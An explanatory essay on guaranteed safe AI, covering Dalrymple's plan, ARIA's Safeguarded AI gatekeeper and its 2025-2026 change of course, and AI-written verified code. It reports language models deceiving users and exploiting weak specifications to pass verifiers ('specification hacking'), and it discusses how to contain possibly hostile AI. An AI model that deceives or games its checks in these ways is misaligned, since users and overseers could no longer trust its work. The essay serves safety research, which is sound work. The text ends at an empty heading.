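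Founders of guarantee agendas have rarely given such a number. This one is mostly a forecast about delivery, because "in time" makes it depend on how soon other people build dangerous AI. It is also fairly high for a plan with so many parts. If the four hypotheses were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74% to give a 30% chance that all four hold.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explained the plan to a wider audience, with a roadmap that Dalrymple largely wrote. Under the roadmap, early experiments would run in the third quarter of 2023, and leading AI companies would formally commit to the plan in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. An international consortium would have to form by 2029. Dalrymple thought the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

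In March 2024, he added a note to the original post saying that his thesis for ARIA had made it "largely outdated", without mentioning the 30%.

### "The only path to controllable AGI"

In September 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a bolder claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the subtitle of *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), they called such systems "the only path to controllable AGI", and in the abstract they called them the only path that "guarantees safe controlled AGI".

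The abstract's version of the claim is almost true by definition, since a guarantee in this sense requires a proof. The subtitle makes the stronger claim that no method short of proof can control AGI. The paper's main argument for this was that malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit weaknesses in any system without a proof of safety.

They proposed to put proofs into both software and hardware. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and provably compliant hardware runs only code with such a proof. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and release a deadly virus, the AI would not produce the design without a proof that it was harmless, and the data centre would not run an uncertified AI. The machine that makes DNA would require its own proof, and so would the drones meant to spread the virus.

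Each of these checks needs a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. For the virus, somebody would have to define which DNA sequences are safe for people. Both men helped write the 2024 paper "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which acknowledged that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

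Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is correct for anything the proof describes, but attackers can do things that the proof's model leaves out, as they did with the Wi-Fi handshake, whose proof was valid.

They gave no probability and no date more specific than "soon". They based their forecast on AI's progress at proving theorems. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one standard collection in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. Their forecast about proof-writing has held up well, but it covered only part of the work. They wanted people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They also expected that the systems finally deployed would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings looked "far too messy" to verify. Developers would have to turn what a network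 had learned into ordinary code.

### A joint framework with graded levels

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio, Russell and twelve others published the joint paper that defined guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues required a specification that reflects how much risk society accepts, a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee, and a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification. They then graded each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

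| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can read | Standard tests |
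| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
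| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | That search, combined with the use of internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

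Dalrymple and colleagues said that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They set no such threshold for the world model or the specification. A system could therefore have a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator, and the proof would be only as informative as the simulator.

Their formal definition was looser than their threshold for strong guarantees because it also accepted an "asymptotic guarantee", which holds only in the limit of unlimited computation. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. Random sampling will eventually find a failure, but there is a 99% chance that the first 10,000 samples will contain none. A level 9 verifier's bound may be far too high, but it can never be lower than the true risk of one in a million.

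*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* made more cautious claims than Tegmark and Omohundro had made eight months earlier. It said that guaranteed safe AI "may be necessary" and "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, and recommended developing it alongside testing and other methods. It also suggested that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off switches, might be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals were not. Its 17 authors, who included Tegmark and Omohundro, had to agree on the wording, so its caution is only weak evidence that the two had become less confident.

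They still expected the approach to apply very widely. Their examples ranged from translating computer code between languages to an AI that plans interventions to stabilise the climate. They gave no probability for any of them.

### The gatekeeper in ARIA's first thesis

By then Dalrymple was running a £59 million programme at ARIA to build such systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out its plan, which centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would work out the consequences of an AI agent's actions and let the agent operate only within agreed limits.

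In the workflow, AI systems of roughly human ability help experts write a specification and a mathematical model of the task and its surroundings. People audit every change. Another AI system, which may be far more capable than people, then trains a neural network to do the task and to be easy to verify. It also searches for a proof that the network meets the specification from every plausible starting condition. A small, formally verified checker examines the proof certificate, and the network is used only if the proof passes.

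The thesis gave a sample specification, which required the AI to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming at least one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

If the AI runs an electricity grid, the formula ignores harm to a patient whose breathing machine would have lost power in a storm whatever the AI did. It counts the harm if the AI cuts power to a patient who would otherwise have been fine, even if this saves five others. The formula also treats one injury and a million deaths as the same event, so a real specification would need separate limits for disasters.

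The number is modest, because if 1,000 independent systems each had exactly this risk, the chance that at least one of them harmed somebody would be about 10%. ARIA said on its website that it wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and parts of aviation work to failure rates closer to one in a billion. But Dalrymple offered the formula only to show what a specification could look like.

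He divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which would challenge something sceptics say:

| Technical area | The sceptics' claim | What ARIA would demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians model systems such as power grids and epidemics |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller that, in simulation, has proved safety bounds and beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
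| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because the economy would simply adopt mainstream AI | An organisation using one in its real operations |

By the end, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials or allocating capacity in 5G phone networks. Success in all three areas would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

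That is a large extrapolation from one narrow domain. Electrical engineers already have good mathematical models of power grids, so a safe grid controller would be weak evidence that anyone can model an economy or a society. The machine learning demonstration would also run in simulation, where the world model is correct by construction, so it would test the proofs and the controller's performance but not the assumptions.

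Dalrymple's largest hope, which concerned international politics, was that AI developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this made the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He gave figures for a simplified model of this in a version of the thesis for screen readers. In the model, people currently believed that the safe route would take 30 years and deliver 3% of the value, so nobody had reason to co-operate. After a successful programme, they would believe it took 13 years and delivered 6%, while the true figures would be 10 years and 20%. Each developer would then do best by co-operating if the others did too.

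These figures describe what would follow from success. Dalrymple attached no probability to them, so they do not replace his earlier 30%.

### Two subtitles for one thesis

The thesis circulated under two subtitles, "constructing guaranteed safety" and "constructing safety by design". The second can look like a retreat from the first, particularly since both versions are numbered 1.1.

Dalrymple published version 1.0 in February 2024. The "guaranteed safety" text came after that, when he was still working out the structure of the machine learning area. The "safety by design" text is later still, because it describes the finished structure. It also uses the verifier levels from the joint paper, so it dates from after May. Dalrymple was using the "safety by design" subtitle by August 2024.

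But ARIA kept the word "guaranteed" in the title of its 12 November 2024 announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*. The demonstration, the three sceptical claims and the targets of 15 years and 5% were also the same under both subtitles. Nora Ammann, who later took over the programme and changed its direction, still described the original aim as economic impact "under mathematical safety guarantees" in her own version of the thesis.

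A less visible edit, to the machine learning area, matters more. Under the first subtitle, this area was about sound bounds. Under the second, Dalrymple widened it to verifier levels 7 to 9, which let in methods whose estimates are certain to be right only in the limit, provided they also search actively for failures. He said the aim was to explore a broader range of approaches. Level 7 is below the joint paper's threshold for a strong guarantee, so within months of its launch the programme was willing to fund work that might not produce one.

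### Whether anyone can write a good enough world model

Years earlier, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI was feasible. He pointed out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

Dalrymple and colleagues answered this well by pointing out that physicists' best theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The harder problem is that people can't compute what the theories imply for anything large. Kolly and Segerie had reassured readers that the model needed only quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A reader who had spent years on quantum chemistry simulations replied that "only" understated the difficulty. Simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube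 one nanometre wide could take hundreds of processors several days.

Another reader of the same post found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and thought AI systems would have to do at least that much to be useful. The joint paper included household robots among its examples, but its safety requirement for them was "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a goal that somebody would still have to turn into a specification.

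Dalrymple, Ammann, Omohundro and their colleagues gave three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 90%. To guarantee a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, the figure in ARIA's sample specification, the same plan would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 million per step. Engineers might justify such a rate for a well-understood machine, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure it for an economy.

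Their second reply was that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means that accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI could plan with a model that no human can read, while people would have to audit the model used in the proof. That model would also have to cover every harmful thing the system might do, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

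The third reply was that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is an advantage over testing because other people can inspect and challenge the assumptions, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to hold.

Computers raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Another reader asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw in the machines that the AI could reach. Someone suggested that the verifier could reject any action that might exploit such a flaw. The reader who had asked doubted that any foreseeable method could do this and still let the AI do useful work. Dalrymple's own plan, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, was to verify the AI's entire computing environment before training a dangerous model. He wrote that the HACMS helicopter project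 had shown that an unhackable environment was possible, but the project showed only that one team of attackers failed over six weeks.

None of these objections is about the theorems. A proof can be valid even if its world model leaves something out, as the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked the lithium-7 reaction. This also weakens Dalrymple's claim that any failure would be a flop. A failure to find a proof is harmless because the system stays contained. But people could also prove a system safe using a world model with a gap that no one has noticed, and then deploy it.

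### People as part of the world

Barwise warned in 1989 that modelling people would be much harder than modelling machines, and critics of guaranteed safe AI raised the same problem. One reader of Dalrymple's 2023 list asked how a specification could rule out an AI that drives people insane with propaganda. The reader argued that a verifier would need a complete account of human values or of good reasoning to tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

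Dalrymple wanted to avoid needing either. He compared the problem to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping the sound below 80 decibels but no understanding of music. A specification could similarly forbid the AI to cross certain boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. He expected such a rule to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, although it would also stop the AI from curing cancer, which occurs inside that boundary.

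His answer to the reader about persuasion was different because persuasion involves no such physical intrusion. The powerful AI would only submit a plan and a proof that the plan met the specification, and would never argue with people about what is good. The world model would also assume almost nothing about how people behave, so the AI could not work out in advance how to influence them. He conceded that somebody could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language.

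The reader was not satisfied, because everything an AI does changes the future in countless small ways, and Dalrymple had not explained how a formula would allow those effects but forbid propaganda.

Dalrymple and colleagues adopted a similar idea in 2024. They doubted that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to an AGI. They proposed listing many ways each person might behave and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

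This makes the assumption about people much safer, but it can also make the specification impossible to meet. Suppose a household robot is about to hand someone a kitchen knife. If the model allows for everything a person could do with a knife, it includes stabbing a neighbour who would have been unharmed if the robot had done nothing. ARIA's sample specification would then forbid the robot from handing over the knife. To permit it, somebody has to assume that people rarely stab their neighbours and estimate the probability that they do.

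### True bounds that are too loose to use

A bound can also be useless if the verifier isn't precise enough. Another reader of the 2023 list doubted that model checking, which proves properties by examining every state a system can reach, could ever work for a model of the world. Existing tools first list the states one by one, and a realistic model has far too many. The alternative is to merge similar states into coarser ones, but the result then depends on how well they are merged.

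Dalrymple replied that a checker can merge states and still produce a bound that is certain to be correct. The bound might be too loose to justify using the system, in which case nobody would deploy it. Certified robustness researchers had met the same problem in much smaller systems, when a correct method could prove only that a fairly robust network made errors on at most 99% of images.

The dispute was over whether researchers could prove useful theorems before it was too late, not whether the theorems would be true. Dalrymple conceded that he did not expect existing methods to scale well and was counting on powerful AI to find better proofs. He agreed that the hardest part was probably the language for building world models out of smaller pieces, and said he wanted researchers to start there.

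One sympathetic reader thought that Dalrymple was aiming for unattainable rigour to be more than 95% sure of success. This reader guessed that a rougher world model, combined with testing the AI in many simulated worlds, could give about 80% confidence. That approach would be much easier to deliver but would no longer provide a guarantee.

### Missing prototypes and a short timetable

Readers also disagreed about how long this would take. One thought the simulation would need 60 years instead of 6. A supporter who had spent more than 20 hours talking with Dalrymple decided to work on the plan anyway, because they saw a 10% to 20% chance that it could become a credible alternative to ordinary large language models within a couple of years.

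Kolly and Segerie also had doubts about the plan because it needed AI close to human level to write the world model, so it could not begin in earnest until dangerous AI was also near. The leading companies would then have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on. Dalrymple used ARIA's targets of 15 years and 5% to try to say when the companies might have a reason to agree to such a pause.

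Several critics asked for a small working example. One, who had tried to restate the plan in simpler terms, told Dalrymple that if its central mathematical idea was sound, there should be a toy example to show it. Dalrymple agreed and said this was on his list. The critic who brought up the robot factory thought researchers should build minimal prototypes early, precisely because the prototypes would probably fail.

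The 2023 roadmap included plans for a prototype, a version of the video game Super Mario with an infra-Bayesian world model. About two years later, a co-author of the post that explained the plan reviewed its progress and found that Dalrymple had done "much better than expected" at raising money and winning over famous scientists, but that neither the game nor the planned AI assistance for model checkers existed. A researcher who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year then asked what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to be. Vanessa Kosoy, who had taught this researcher the theory, could not guess either.

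The author still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period, but wrote that "it's probably not going to happen in time". The author did not recommend more work on "safe by design" AI to policymakers, citing the lack of prototypes as the main reason. ARIA later invited researchers to build small working versions of the gatekeeper and suggested testing them on Atari games.

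## How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for £18 million of Safeguarded AI's £59 million budget. The winner would set up an organisation to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. By the end of November, ARIA had cancelled the award, and it moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It published its reasons and later a new thesis, so outsiders can compare the two plans in detail, which few guarantee agendas allow.

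### What the £18 million was meant to buy

ARIA's call for proposals described a "secure production facility" that would contain frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) while using it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA wanted a British non-profit to run the facility and ruled out companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants could write up to 10 pages about the research and up to 40 about the organisation, and they needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

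The chosen team would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Under the call's timeline for the rest of the programme, the theorists would deliver a full definition of the language for world models, specifications and proofs in September 2026. Software teams would finish building the tools by September 2027, and the applications teams would deliver products ready for use or real pilot projects by the end of that year.

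In the call, ARIA asked applicants to predict how much their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work, and this question turned out to be important.

### How ARIA decided to stop

ARIA explained the cancellation in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop.

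The decision was quick. Close to the application deadline of 1 October, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. It had not occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple soon agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved it on a call.

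Dalrymple attributed his expectation to the falling value of the work and did not discuss the quality of the bids, so outsiders can't tell whether a very strong application would have changed his mind. ARIA's first round of funding had already supported up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals.

His argument fits some parts of the cancelled work better than others. AI companies have good commercial reasons to build models that write code and mathematics, which would help with world models and proofs. They have much less reason to train controllers that are easy to verify, and networks not trained for this are often hard to verify.

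### The two plans compared

Ammann published version 2 of the thesis in May 2026. She gave two reasons for the new direction: AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

| | First plan, 2024 to mid-2025 | Version 2, May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final demonstration | AI that improves on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in at least one narrow domain | "Credible proof points" on important systems, plus an open-source toolkit | Loosened |
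| Machine learning | A trained controller with proved safety bounds that beats uncertified ones in simulation | No separate research area, though the tools should be able to describe and check neural controllers | Dropped |
| Use in practice | An organisation using such a system in its real operations | Verified systems that real users can evaluate, with the most important uses coming after the programme | Loosened |
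| International consensus | Agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees | Greater resilience to AI risks, because timely consensus is "less likely" | Dropped as the main route |
| Domains | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials, 5G networks | Cybersecurity first, then the earlier domains, computer hardware and scientific models | Narrowed at first, widened later |
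| Tools | A modelling language and proof checker, mainly for physical systems under computer control | A toolkit that also covers software and hardware, built for large numbers of AI agents | Widened |
| Reliability of AI | A verified checker tests proofs from an untrusted AI | The same principle, with an open question about how much AI can help | Doubt made explicit |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | Kept |

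ARIA had not met any of the original end-of-programme promises by December 2026, but none was due until the end of 2027.

The most important change to the demonstration is that version 2 no longer requires the AI to do better than existing operations. It only lets users compare the results with what they already have. The economic target changed less. In the first thesis, the target was a domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds in total, and in version 2 it is one worth hundreds of millions a year. These targets are similar, since £200 million a year for 20 years is worth about £2.8 billion today at a discount rate of 3.5%.

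Version 2 also has fewer dates. Ammann wrote that the programme would keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is sensible when AI is changing quickly, but a funder will find it harder to judge in 2027 whether the programme has succeeded.

### Why ARIA gave up on consensus

To explain the lost hope of consensus, ARIA wrote on the programme page that it had assumed AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and that it now considered this assumption false.

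A gatekeeper protects people only if whoever controls a dangerous AI chooses to use one. Anyone who can download the model can run it without a gatekeeper, so an agreement among the leading companies would not be enough. ARIA decided to focus on protecting the things that such an AI might attack. The first thesis listed making society more resilient to rogue AI as one hoped-for result of a successful programme, while version 2 makes it the main aim.

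The programme also changed its policy on openness. Under the earlier plan, much of the machine learning research would not have been public by default, and the new organisation would have shared safety information with partners abroad. Version 2 makes the tools open source or freely licensed by default. In November, Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on these tools. A small proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof, unlike a test, has to cover every case. This works only if someone other than the model sets the specification, since the model could otherwise pick one that is easy to prove but guarantees little.

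### Cybersecurity as the first test

Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, and moving online exposed them to attack. The HACMS project had already protected a helicopter's flight controls with verified software, and he thought AI might make such work faster and cheaper.

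A firewall is also much easier to specify than an AI that manages an epidemic. Its specification might be that no message reaches a pump's controller unless an authorised machine sent it. This specification concerns only data, and the world model it requires consists mostly of computers, which engineers understand well. A verified firewall would therefore show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but it would do little to answer the sceptics who doubted that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world.

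Version 2 still includes plans for harder domains. Ammann wants tools that can describe epidemics, the climate and whole economies, but she suggests that for scientific models it may be necessary to check consistency instead of correctness. That would be a weaker guarantee, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

### How far the AI has to be trusted

Ammann points out that once a verified checker tests the proofs, the trusted base consists largely of the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. AI agents will also help write these. An unreliable agent could propose a specification with a loophole, and a small team supervising many agents might not notice it.

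Version 2 therefore lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". It also proposes software that monitors a running system and raises an alarm when observations stop fitting the world model. In the example of the water tank with a rusty valve, this software would detect that the valve had not closed after 2 units of time, though perhaps too late to prevent the first overflow.

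### Failed forecasts and untested theorems

When ARIA announced the change in November 2025, it said that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. This is plausible if the vision is that AI should produce work with proofs people can check, but harder to accept if it includes global agreement to run superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers, because six months later ARIA called timely agreement less likely. ARIA never gave a probability for either outcome, so nobody can measure how much its confidence fell.

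ARIA changed course because it had been wrong about how fast AI would improve and who would have access to it, and because it had lost hope of agreement in time. These were judgements about delivery and about whether the result would still matter when it arrived. Nobody had refuted a theorem or shown that the gatekeeper could not work.

Faster AI progress made proofs easier to produce, so some of the promised theorems became more likely to be proved. But it also left less time to persuade governments and companies to rely on them. A plan can therefore become less likely to work in time even as the mathematics gets easier.

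ARIA stopped before running the experiment that might have shown whether critics were right that the world is too complex to model, so the cancellation does not prove them right either.

### A new director and the results so far

Before version 2 appeared, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor and Ammann became its director. ARIA said that Dalrymple had decided on the change and that Ammann had in effect already been running the programme alongside him. Existing contracts for the tools stayed the same. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, but let the first-round projects finish.

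One of those projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It had also built mathematical models of how the chains operate, identified promising uses for AI and begun working with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it is not yet the safeguarded system in daily use promised in the first thesis.

The theorists' results are also hard to judge from outside. In September 2026, when their full language definition had originally been due, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an "intended output", though the wording may have been out of date. The page marked several theory projects as closed, which may only mean that their grants had ended. One was led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism was part of Dalrymple's plans in 2022.

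ARIA opened a call, with a deadline of 1 July 2026, for some teams to build verified software and others to attack it as part of its cybersecurity projects. In December, its funding page still said that it would announce the winners "in the coming months". By then, ARIA had also opened a rolling call for more builders, who would work in eight-week cycles while a central red team tested each verified system. A year after changing course, the programme had a clearer way to test its guarantees.

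### Dalrymple's own change of mind

Dalrymple had also become more optimistic about AI itself. He explained why in two written dialogues in early 2026, under his online name, davidad. In *Dialogue*, he and Gabriel Alfour, who wants AI development to slow down, discussed whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, a concept of goodness that very different minds would all discover. The other dialogue was with Vals, the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety.

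In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad (David Dalrymple) discussed how Dalrymple's views had changed. Around 2012, he did not worry about AI because he expected highly intelligent minds to be drawn towards good values. He changed his mind after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which showed him that a machine could become brilliant at strategy without learning anything about right and wrong. He wrote his 2022 plan for proving AI safe during this more pessimistic period.

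By 2026, he thought large language models were different because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. In his view, the most efficient way to make an AI capable involves teaching it almost every human concept, including moral ones. He believed the best models now understood what it means to be good, and that this made alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

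He agreed that they often try to deceive their users. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. He blamed much of the bad behaviour on training for coding tasks and on hostile instructions from developers.

### Why 30% and 5 to 8% are not comparable

Dalrymple told Vals that he still considered "the 5-8% risk" unacceptable. He did not define the risk or say what period it covered, but from the context it seems to be the chance that AI development on its present course ends in catastrophe.

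His earlier figure of 30% was the chance that one particular plan would work in time. The two numbers are probabilities of different events, so they do not show that he lowered his estimate of the danger from 70% to about 7%.

If the plan's success would prevent a catastrophe, the old figure of a 30% chance of success is compatible with any risk of catastrophe from zero to 70%, because something else might still prevent one if the plan fails. If half of the failures led to catastrophe, the total risk would be 35%. If a tenth did, it would be 7%, which is within his new range.

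His writing about alignment is good evidence that he became more optimistic, but a comparison of the two numbers is not. He gave no new probability for the original plan in either dialogue.

### Alfour's objections, and others

Alfour denied that anyone, human or machine, has discovered a natural abstraction of good. If someone had, he would expect it to help settle long-running disputes, such as the one over abortion, and to produce better ways for people to co-operate. Dalrymple replied that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before they could precisely define an integral, so slow progress does not show there is nothing to find.

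They also disagreed about what the models' behaviour shows. Alfour found that Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, often deceived him, and he expected that giving it more power "would go terribly". Dalrymple saw similar behaviour but thought he saw a more truthful tendency underneath. A few lies in ordinary use do not show which of them is right about a much more powerful system.

Alfour's most serious doubt was about how Dalrymple had reached his view. Dalrymple said his confidence had returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He thought existing benchmarks measured the models' goodness poorly, and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience could judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour answered that anyone, however clever, who spends that long with a system picks up its associations and tastes.

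Dalrymple accepted part of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if his own judgement had been his only concern, and he wanted some people to avoid them as a precaution. But he thought understanding the models mattered more. In the comments on the *Dialogue*, he advised people to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour considered this advice harmful, because someone who stops finding deceptions may only have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple said he still found deceptions every day.

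Other people can't check an impression formed over 1,000 hours the way they could check a proof certificate, which is a weakness in the evidence even if Dalrymple is right. He made one dated prediction, that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would be gone by 2032, but he and Alfour would probably disagree about whether it had come true.

A reader also objected that a model may know what is good without caring about it, and that a group of well-meaning models can still cause harm together, particularly when they deal with models that other people have trained or instructed differently. Another reader, commenting on the dialogue with Vals, called the theory behind Dalrymple's optimism "only a promissory note".

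Dalrymple thought a pause would have been better in 2023, but that openly available models were now so close to dangerous abilities that people needed better AI quickly to defend themselves. He therefore favoured letting AI systems help improve their successors. Vals asked whether it was wise to rely on such impressions rather than pause, since a pause might lower the risk whichever theory is right. Vals also pointed out that training a frontier model is still expensive, so open development may not yet be as dangerous as Dalrymple assumed.

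### What he now wants proofs for

Dalrymple told Alfour that he was still working on tools for formal verification, and that critical systems should definitely not rely on today's models unless the models have to use such tools. His 2022 plan used proofs to get useful work from an AI that might be hostile. In 2026, he mainly wanted to use proofs to catch the mistakes and remaining deceptions of AI that he thought was basically well-intentioned, and to help it rewrite the world's critical software before attackers exploit flaws in it.

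This fits ARIA's new direction, and his confidence in AI was already returning in 2025, while he still ran the programme. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, open access to dangerous models and the fading hope of consensus, and does not mention his views on machine morality. Version 2 is also more cautious than his views, since Ammann still treats the reliability of future models as an open question.

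## Proofs written by AI and what they changed, 2025 to 2026

Dalrymple's hope that AI could help rewrite the world's critical software depends on proofs becoming easy to produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro similarly expected advanced AI to make provably safe systems technically feasible "soon". Omohundro has also written that AI will probably soon produce systems with verified safety proofs "rapidly and cheaply". He noted that people could already do this work, but it was so laborious that they usually attempted it only when the stakes were high.

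The two were right about mathematics and about many small programs. There is less evidence of a saving for larger software, and none of it covers systems whose safety depends on the physical world or on what people do.

### How a model proves and a program checks

Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, calls the method "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested language models on this as follows:

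1. The researchers give the model a file that contains a specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the model's text for known ways of cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to accept a missing proof.
4. The verification software checks the completed file.
5. If either check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with five attempts on most tasks.

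The model cannot change the specification, because otherwise it could replace a hard requirement with a trivial one. As with any proof certificate, people can check the proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Tegmark says 300 lines of Python are enough for the check.

That description fits Lean best. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant with a small core, called the kernel, that checks every proof. Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for programs written in Rust, hand the routine steps to automatic solvers. This spares the model much of the work, but users must trust a larger and less transparent program.

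### A sorting program that passes and sorts nothing

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The proof is short and valid, so the checker accepts it. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

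Adding that requirement carelessly leaves other loopholes. For the list 3, 1, 1, useless programs could get away with the following:

| What the specification requires | A program that meets it | Output for 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Always returns an empty list | (empty) |
| Ascending order and the right length | Replaces every item with 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, and every output item occurs in the input | Replaces every item with the smallest one | 1, 1, 1 |
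| The same, and every input item occurs in the output | Sorts the distinct items, then repeats the largest to fill the list | 1, 3, 3 |
| Ascending order, and every value occurs as often as in the input | Only a program that really sorts | 1, 1, 3 |

The fourth program gives the right answer for any list without repeated numbers, so testing it only on such lists would not reveal the fault. Even the last specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that took a century to sort ten numbers would meet it.

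AI systems do find loopholes like these. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding them when the verifier accepted their work. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from "specification hacking", Tan's term for exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models correct their work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

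Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful programs by hand. The specification was too weak in about 9% of them and poorly translated from another language in a further 15%, so in roughly a quarter of the sample the model had proved something other than what the original task intended.

One defence is to test the specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, wrote specifications for 189 small programming tasks and checked that each specification rejects a set of wrong answers, typically 12. One task is to remove an item from a list. If the program has to remove the third item from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the specification must accept [1, 2, 4, 5] and reject both [1, 2, 4] and [2, 2, 4, 5]. These tests catch many gaps in specifications, but only those that somebody thought to test for.

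### Scores on benchmarks of verified code

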